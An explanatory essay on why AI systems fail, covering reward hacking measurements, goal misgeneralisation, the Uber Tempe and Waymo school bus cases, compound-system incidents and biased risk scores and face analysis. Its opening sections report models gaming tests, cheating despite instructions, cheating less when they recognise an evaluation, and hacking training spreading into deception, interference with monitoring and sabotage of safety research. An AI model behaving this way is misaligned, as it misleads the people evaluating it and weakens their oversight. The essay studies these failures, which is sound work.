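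Several groups have measured how often this happens, mostly on tasks chosen because they are hard. On code-optimisation problems in 2025, *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* classified an average of 30% of models' solutions as hacks, using repeated verdicts from another language model. Rogero cites higher figures from 2026. In tests by the evaluation organisation METR, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of one set of tasks. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The tasks and definitions differ too much for an average of these rates to be meaningful, and none of the rates is an estimate of how often models cheat in ordinary use.

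Hacking can make a test nearly useless as a measure of ability. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) avoids part of this problem by recording separately whether a run produced the right result and whether it used an exploit.

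Some models look for shortcuts even when none are available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine coding models three attempts at each of 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with the network blocked and the later fixes removed. Nearly every model still searched the machine for a ready-made answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled and mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned this in training environments where answers had leaked. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't establish the cause.

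In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) give more direct evidence about training. They built eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unwanted. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the checker tests only the format, so an invented summary passes. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

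They then compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the model with this training exploited the settings more often, by 32% to 170%. Across the pairs, the increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits with much of the training having used maths and coding problems. Greater ability may explain part of the difference, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

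Misunderstanding the task doesn't usually explain why models hack. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models could recognise that their behaviour went against users' intentions and disavowed cheating when asked. METR also tried different instructions, and Rogero reproduces the results. The hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to "reward hack", and 95% with a request to use only methods that the designer likely intended.

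Habit within a run may also matter. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play Wordle, a word-guessing game, in series of ten games. The models had a memory that lasted between games, and the solution was hidden where they could find it. They often needed several games to discover this hack, but after using it once, they used it at a much higher rate than the overall rate. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because a model that has found the solution once can use its memory to find it again.

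The latest models do better on some of these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very hard security tasks in which a model could steal the answer from a planted target it wasn't assigned to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks during training. It warns that a zero on this narrow test doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary.

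A model may also cheat less in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In a tentative post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a new benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But in one environment, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line only cut Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%.

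### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to hack rewards and then trained it on real coding tasks that it could hack. As Rogero reports, learning to hack also sharply increased the model's deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

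The misspecified objective explains only part of this behavior. It rewarded the model for passing tests by any means, so it directly encouraged the hacks, but passing a coding test didn't require sabotaging safety research.

A remedy called "inoculation prompting" supports the distinction. Developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The tests still reward the same hacks, but the model is now following instructions when it uses them, and the other bad behaviour spreads less. Researchers don't yet understand well why this works, and Rogero notes gaps in the protection. Still, if the spread can change while the reward stays the same, it must also depend on what the model learns from being rewarded.

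### A right objective and a wrong goal

A system can learn the wrong goal even if its objective is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

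Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The designers wanted it to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. In the training levels, though, going right earned the same reward as going for the coin, so the agent could have learned either goal, and going right appears to have been easier to learn.

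A success rate alone can hide this failure, because an agent that runs through a level often bumps into the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at staying alive, not that it sometimes pursued the coin.

Researchers remedied this by changing the training levels while keeping the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agent got much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and that agent learned to find coins anywhere.

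Alignment researchers call these two kinds of failure outer and inner alignment failures, terms that come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Outer alignment means that the stated objective matches the intended one, and inner alignment means that the goal a system has learned matches the stated objective. Rewarding the boat for points was a failure of outer alignment, while the CoinRun agent's preference for going right was a failure of inner alignment.

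The 2019 paper used "inner alignment" more narrowly, for learned systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, and it called its argument speculative. Whether the CoinRun agent searches in this way doesn't matter here, because Langosco and colleagues require only that an agent acts capably and appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, where an agent in unfamiliar surroundings does nothing sensible. A capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous, since it can use its abilities to cause very bad results.

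### The full-achievement test

If we define the true objective to include everything anybody wants, every failure becomes a misspecified objective, and the term helps an engineer no more than the instruction "Do What I Mean". The designers of CoinRun wanted an agent that would find the coin anywhere, so even their choice of training levels would count as misspecifying the objective.

Skalse and colleagues argue that the reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if we treat it as a proxy for someone's broad values. That is a good reason to be careful with narrow rewards, but the argument applies to all of them, so we can't use it to identify what went wrong in a particular case.

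The full-achievement test, which is not a standard tool in the field, applies to one particular harm and one stated objective. We write down the objective that people actually used, imagine that the system fully achieved it in the situation where the harm occurred, and check whether the same harm remains. If it does, the objective was at fault; otherwise, we need to look at the data, the equipment or the people in charge.

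A study app that achieves the highest possible maths mark still leaves the pupil with no French, so its objective was wrong. If the CoinRun agent had fully achieved its objective, it would have collected the coin, so the failure had another cause. We have to imagine success in the new levels, because the agent already reached the coin reliably in the old ones. To apply this test, we still have to judge what counts as harm, but we don't need a complete list of what everyone values.

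Sometimes the stated objective doesn't cover the new situation. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. The training reward never distinguished colour from shape, so we can't say which choice would have achieved the stated objective.

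The test is also less clear when a system can fully achieve its objective in either a harmful or a harmless way. A coding model, for example, can pass every test by writing good software or by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Looking at what the model did helps show whether the objective was at fault. It was if the model got full marks by exploiting the flaw, because the objective scored the exploit as highly as good software. If the model wrote bad code and failed the tests, the objective at least marked the bad code down.

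Some objectives can never be fully achieved. A factory told to maximise output can always make more bottles. The harm may grow or shrink as a system gets better at such an objective, and the direction can change along the way. In Gao and colleagues' curves, the same training that improves answers early on makes them worse later.

A system may also have several stated objectives. A coding model might be rewarded in training for passing coding tests, then receive a written instruction not to cheat. If it cheats, it violates the instruction but does what the rewards encouraged, so our test gives a different answer for each objective. We therefore have to name the objective before applying the test. This will matter for the AI agents of July 2026, whose training and instructions may have conflicted.

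## Which accidents happen without a wrong objective?

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe suits the full-achievement test well because investigators recorded what each part of the system did in the final seconds. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at about 44 mph when a woman pushed her bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

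### What the software detected

The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used them to detect objects, sort them into classes such as vehicle or pedestrian, and predict where each one was going. From this data the NTSB reconstructed how the software had classified the woman:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
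| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, by turns | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar first detected her when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever her class changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her crossing the road. Instead, it predicted her path from a typical goal for her current class. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually travel along it, so the software predicted that she would too when it put her in one of those classes. Unknown objects had no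 goal, so it treated them as stationary.

Uber's designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people jaywalk, and its training course used motorised dummies on a closed track to teach operators to watch for jaywalkers.

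### The suppressed braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The software was not designed to alert the operator when the delay began.

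After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if harder braking would have made the crash less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. If braking builds up at 5 metres per second cubed for 1.2 seconds, the car loses

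$$\frac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 3.6 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 8 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20, which would have doubled the loss to about 16 mph with the same maximum braking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, in which the car detected the victim early enough to stop, is therefore only partly right. The software detected an object in time but recognised the danger too late.

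The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car had no way to prioritize conflicting braking commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its automatic brakes avoided the crash in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on the braking conflict so both systems could run together.

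### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

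The operator's job was to supervise automation that rarely fails, which people do badly. They tend to stop watching closely, which researchers call automation complacency. Better automation can therefore make the remaining failures harder to catch. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

Until about five months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on the software's behaviour. A new tablet made the notes easier to take, so Uber gave both jobs to one person and put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

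The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing of the road after taking drugs. A decorative brick pattern on the central strip looked like a path and may have encouraged people to cross there, although signs directed them to the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

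### Testing each cause

The car had no single objective that covered all these causes, so we need to name a target for each part:

| Cause | Target | What if that part had fully met its target? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classes | Classify every object correctly | The software could have predicted her crossing from her movement |
| Wrong paths | Predict where every object will go | The car could have slowed down seconds earlier |
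| Suppressed braking | Avoid false alarms, and brake hard only to prevent a crash | The same crash |
| Inattentive operator | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | Probably no crash, or a less severe one |
| Poor supervision | Catch operators who use their phones | Uber would probably have retrained or dismissed her |

Only the braking rule fails the test. It worked as designed, but its designers had considered the problems false alarms cause and given no weight to the benefit of hitting somebody more slowly. Even this judgement depends on whether we treat the operator as part of the system, because Uber expected an attentive operator to brake when the software didn't.

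The designers left jaywalking out of the paths the software considered for pedestrians. This may also look like a misspecified objective, but a prediction that the woman would travel along the lane was still wrong by the software's own measure of success. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which kept an object's history and could assign pedestrians a jaywalking goal, the car started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

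### A robotaxi and a school bus

Robotaxis can carry passengers without an operator on board, but people still influence what they do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo robotaxi passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta, according to its notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. A letter citing 19 similar incidents in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

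Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had updated the affected cars by mid-November.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, about two months after the update. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up pupils. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

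The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give a probable cause, but on the facts so far, the car stopped correctly and set off again after a person gave it false information. An accurate answer should have kept it waiting, so this case doesn't point to a wrong objective either. The person's mistake in Austin undid a correct decision by the software, whereas in Tempe the company relied on a person to correct the software.

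Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry will examine why. The January case is one reason to look beyond the software, because a car can wait correctly and still receive a wrong answer.

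### Must an accident depart from the designer's intent?

Amodei and colleagues define an accident by what the designer had in mind. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe argue from real cases, including Tempe, that this definition is too narrow.

An accident can happen when a safety feature works as designed but people fail to use it. Raji and Dobbe describe a Tesla driver who died near Williston, Florida, in 2016, when the car's Autopilot didn't distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. The driver could have overridden Autopilot at any time, so the car was safely interruptible by a technical standard. But the driver relied on Autopilot too much to be ready to intervene.

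Some harm also results from designers getting what they want. Netflix wanted better recommendations, and the contest it ran to improve them exposed customers' private records and led to a lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe also mention poorly paid workers who label disturbing material for AI companies. If we look only for departures from the designer's intent, we miss harm that the designer knew about and accepted.

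They also object to treating failures as surprises when companies could foresee them. Uber and Tesla were in effect testing unfinished products in public, which were "*expected* to fail". This is a serious problem for the definition by Amodei and colleagues, which requires an "unexpected" result. Uber had trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, so it must have expected to encounter them.

The best reply starts from Rohin Shah's point that people can call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The same applies to harm that a company could foresee. An airline expects some of its engines to fail over the years and has a duty to prepare for them, but it doesn't intend any of the failures. The NTSB calls its Tempe document an accident report, though it lists risks that Uber should have managed. The NTSB's rules also prevent it from assigning blame, which lets it study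 causes separately from liability.

This reply works for Tempe and Williston if we define an accident more widely, as unintended harm. It works less well for Netflix, because the company shared the records deliberately. A company that knowingly trades other people's privacy for a better product may not want to hurt them, but calling the result an accident would hide the choice it made.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the cause of the Tempe crash and traced contributing factors to inadequate safety culture, so Raji and Dobbe overstate the finding when they give safety culture as the official cause. Their wider argument doesn't depend on this detail, because the NTSB also found that the company's culture helped create the conditions for the operator's distraction.

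### Accidents as a property of the whole system

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will eventually have accidents even if every component is well made. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy apply this theory of "normal accidents" to AI. The theory covers systems whose parts interact in complex ways that operators can't easily follow, and are so tightly coupled that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that more complex AI components with wider roles make a system harder to understand and so lead to more normal accidents.

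An early example comes from adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves while running a machine. Such a controller could work well for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then settle down again. During calm periods its input carried too little information about the machine, so its estimates slowly drifted. Eventually the bad estimates caused oscillation, which supplied enough information to correct them. The controller's goal stayed the same throughout. Designers couldn't predict the problem by studying the controller alone, because it appeared only when the controller was running a real machine.

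Perrow's theory also suggests a dilemma, because central control makes a system simpler but couples its parts more tightly, while local control loosens the coupling but makes the system more complex. Critics point to organisations that have avoided major accidents for long periods by training people constantly, sharing a strong safety culture and letting staff on the spot make decisions. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss an attempt to reconcile the two views through "practical drift", in which a good safety record makes people complacent and everyday practice gradually moves away from written procedure. When something unusual then requires everyone to act together quickly, they are no longer prepared.

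Practical drift fits the Tempe crash better than Perrow's original theory does. Investigators had little trouble explaining how each part had contributed, so incomprehensible interactions didn't cause the crash. Uber's procedures required operators to keep their hands near the wheel and banned phones, but practice had moved far enough from those rules for an operator to watch television.

Even if accidents are inevitable in the long run, a system that would have one disaster in ten thousand years may be safe enough to use for twenty. The theory is more useful for deciding where to reduce complexity or allow more time to react than for predicting when an accident will happen.

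Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In her account, safety depends on constraints, such as "the car must not drive into a person", and on the people, rules and machines that enforce them. Regulators control companies, managers control operators, and operators control machines. Each controller needs an accurate enough picture of what it controls, a way to act on it, and feedback about the result. An accident can happen if a constraint is missing, or if a controller can't enforce one because the feedback is missing or wrong.

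In Tempe, the software suppressed its braking without alerting the operator, so she had no prompt to look up. Managers could have got feedback from the camera recordings but seldom watched them, and Arizona had no approval process that might have exposed these gaps. In Austin, the remote assistant gave false feedback to a car that was waiting correctly. These failures are different, but an investigator can find both by looking for missing control and feedback.

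Dobbe has applied Leveson's ideas to AI. He argues that a model's design alone can't make it safe, because safety also depends on where people use the model, whom it affects and which institutions govern it. An engineer should therefore first identify the hazards of the whole system, then design controls for each. These controls might include a second operator as well as better software.

Leveson's framework can also describe a misspecified objective, as a constraint that somebody left out of a controller's goal. The study app in the previous section, for example, had no constraint setting a minimum amount of French for a pupil to study. Investigators can therefore use the same method for accidents and misspecified objectives, but the two need different fixes. The school has to change what the app maximises, whereas changing the driving software's objective wouldn't have made Uber's managers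 watch the recordings.

### Failures between AI components

Many AI products now combine several components, such as a search tool, a language model and a program that coordinates them. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in such systems. They took 97 from public records of twelve open-source projects and 53 from companies that reported them anonymously. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting components, have a documented cause, and affect users or trigger an alert to staff on call.

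Two researchers independently coded each incident, then grouped the causes into 23 types by where the failure began. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They reached that figure after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it doesn't measure how well they agreed at first.

| Where the failure began | Share of incidents | Example |
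|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 25.3% | The search index is out of date |
| Generation | 20.7% | The model makes things up from irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 19.3% | One slow tool holds up the rest of the system |
| Orchestration | 18.7% | The coordinating program repeats a failed step endlessly |
| Integration | 16.0% | Two components encode text differently |

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new model for comparing texts, but the part that processed users' questions still used the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search tool kept returning documents, and the language model kept writing fluent answers from them. No one investigated until a user complained nine days later.

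Such silent failures made up 51% of the incidents and took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Paul and Nandy tested checks between components. One check requires an average similarity above 0.62 before the language model can use the documents. The faulty search scored 0.41, so this check would have stopped it. In experiments with deliberately introduced faults, such checks caught 73% of silent failures, but the experiments used only one test system, with six components.

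This failure passes the full-achievement test, as Tempe does, because a search tool that had fully achieved its objective would have returned relevant documents. But we can't use the study to estimate what share of all AI failures happen in systems with sound objectives. The company incidents came from only a few organisations, and the public ones were heavily skewed towards two popular software frameworks. The study excluded systems with only one component, and it classified failures by where they began, with no separate category for a wrong objective. Some types of failure, such as those caused by instructions planted in documents to mislead a model, may also involve attackers, and those cases wouldn't count as accidents.

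### Random error and consistent error

An AI model can also fail in one attempt and succeed in the next, with the same instructions and the same components. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error was consistent and how much varied between attempts. They used a standard formula:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

This is bias in the statistical sense. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and one model always answers 12. Its bias is 2 and its variance is 0, so its mean squared error is 4. A second model answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Its average answer is correct, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 4, which gives it the same error as the first model. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

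The experiments usually used at least 30 attempts at each question from models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety. The random share of error was larger when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Difficulty is unlikely to fully explain this pattern, even though harder questions usually take longer. Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. This doesn't establish that the extra length caused the randomness, because a model's reasoning may also run longer once it has become confused.

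Making models larger didn't reliably make their errors less random. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became less random as models grew, while errors on the hardest questions tended to become more random, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced their statistical bias faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it consistently.

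Hägele and colleagues compare random failures to industrial accidents. A model with a stable wrong goal should keep moving towards the same kind of bad result, and greater ability may help it get there. Changing the goal may not help when a model makes a different mistake each time, because those mistakes don't lead towards any one result. Such a model needs safeguards that catch or correct mistakes, much as a factory needs alarms and backup safety systems.

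One such correction is to average several attempts. On science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while statistical bias stayed the same. This works for questions with a right answer but is often impractical in the physical world, where a car, for example, can't repeat its drive past a school bus and average the results.

The comparison with industrial accidents has limits, because a consistent error doesn't require a wrong goal. Uber's software discarded an object's history every time its class changed, and it never treated jaywalking as a possible goal when predicting a pedestrian's path. Both faults were built into the design, so they could recur on every trip. Across repeated crossings like the one in Tempe, much of the software's error might have been consistent, even though its goal was to predict paths correctly.

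The experiments also provide little evidence about how often wrong objectives cause harm. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets and believed they matched what people wanted. They warn that where a target is badly specified, the resulting consistent error could come to dominate as models become more capable. Their coding measure would miss some of that error because it counts the tests a program passes, so a model that passed every test by exploiting a flaw in them would score zero error.

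## Is a biased system one that was given the wrong objective?

Gabriel and Ghazavi group commercial face analysis, the health-care risk score and predictive policing as "social value misalignment", because none of them meets society's requirements of fairness. The label describes the outcomes, but these systems became biased in different ways, so an engineer can't tell from it whether to change the objective, the data or the way people use the system.

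### A risk score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so they use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans each year.

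The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. Unlike most outsiders, they could also see the software's inputs, objective and scores, and how ill the patients turned out to be. The software calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

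At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues also found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The gap arose because the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All of the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including transport, the demands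 of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

Two equally ill patients might cost $9,000 and $7,200 next year because the second finds it harder to get to a clinic. A perfect predictor of cost would rank the first higher, so the score fails the full-achievement test. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

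The study contains two corrections that are easy to confuse. One is a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the group that qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measures how large the gap was, but a hospital couldn't use it to select patients because it relies on knowing how ill they turned out to be.

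The other correction was something a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models in the same way and changed only the target:

| Prediction target | Black patients among the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Black patients made up 11.9% of the whole sample. Changing the target to chronic conditions made the model worse at finding expensive patients. The top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs under the new model, compared with 16.5% under the model that predicted costs.

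The software's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is unusually good evidence about cause, because the patients, inputs and training process stayed the same. The new target is still a proxy, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded.

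Human review did little to raise the share of Black patients in the programme. They made up 19.2% of the people who joined. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from each band of scores, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised it to 29.2%.

Whether cost was a misspecified objective depends on what the hospital wanted. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice, since such programmes exist partly to save money. If a hospital cared only about savings, the score would be roughly what it intended, and any complaint would be about the hospital's priorities.

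### Face analysis that failed some people more than others

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. In spring 2017 they ran the photographs through three commercial products that label a face as male or female. The products misclassified these shares of each group:

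| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's product misclassified one in five darker-skinned women, which its overall error rate of 6.3% doesn't show. Poor photographs don't explain the gap well. The South African pictures had consistent lighting and poses and included people with a wide range of skin types, yet the product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them and made no errors on anyone else.

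The products' task was to label every face correctly. If they had fully achieved this, every error rate in the table would be zero, so there could be no gap. The health-care score is different because it would still be biased if it fully achieved its objective.

A shortage of suitable training data is the most likely cause. The companies didn't disclose their data, but lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two public collections that researchers used to test such software. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data, but their audit couldn't check this.

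A sound objective can still influence who suffers from the errors that remain. Training usually minimises the average loss, as with the spam filter. Suppose that 95% of the training faces are lighter-skinned and 5% are darker-skinned. One model gets 1% of the lighter faces and 30% of the darker faces wrong, for an average error of

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 2.45\%$$

Suppose one model makes far more errors on darker faces than on lighter ones, but its average error is below 3%. Another model gets 3% of both groups wrong. If the loss counts only errors, training will favor the first model. A developer could respond by giving errors on darker faces more weight, which changes the objective, or by collecting more photographs. Either might work, so a successful remedy alone doesn't show that the original objective was wrong.

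The test gives a different result for another harm. The products offered only two labels, and Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that this doesn't capture the complexities of gender or address transgender identities. Perfect accuracy on those two labels would not help a person whom neither describes.

### How the gaps stand now

The most recent official tests mostly concern face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, so we can't tell from them whether the 2017 gap in labelling men and women has closed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 review of these tests, Patrick Grother of NIST describes broad and lasting gains in accuracy but still lists demographics among the caveats (Grother, 2026).

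Grother's presentation includes results for one algorithm comparing photographs of different men aged 20 to 35. With the same threshold for everybody, it wrongly declared a match in about 1 in 24,000 comparisons of men from Eastern Europe and about 1 in 1,550 comparisons of men from West Africa, a 15-fold difference. Other algorithms may have larger or smaller gaps.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* separates two kinds of error. Missed matches depend strongly on image quality, so poor lighting that under-exposes dark-skinned faces can cause more missed matches for people with dark skin. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good, and one possible cause is that the training images contained too few people from some groups. Neither explanation requires a wrong objective, because a perfect matcher would make neither kind of error.

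In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to compare a suspect's picture with custody photographs. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, at a lower setting the software suggested a wrong match in 0.04% of searches for white people who weren't in the custody database, compared with 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, said it had since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the problem earlier.

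The software was only part of the problem. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The owner of a face recognition system chooses how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Lowering this threshold produces more correct matches but also more wrong ones. If the algorithm is worse at telling members of some group apart, most of the extra wrong matches may fall on that group.

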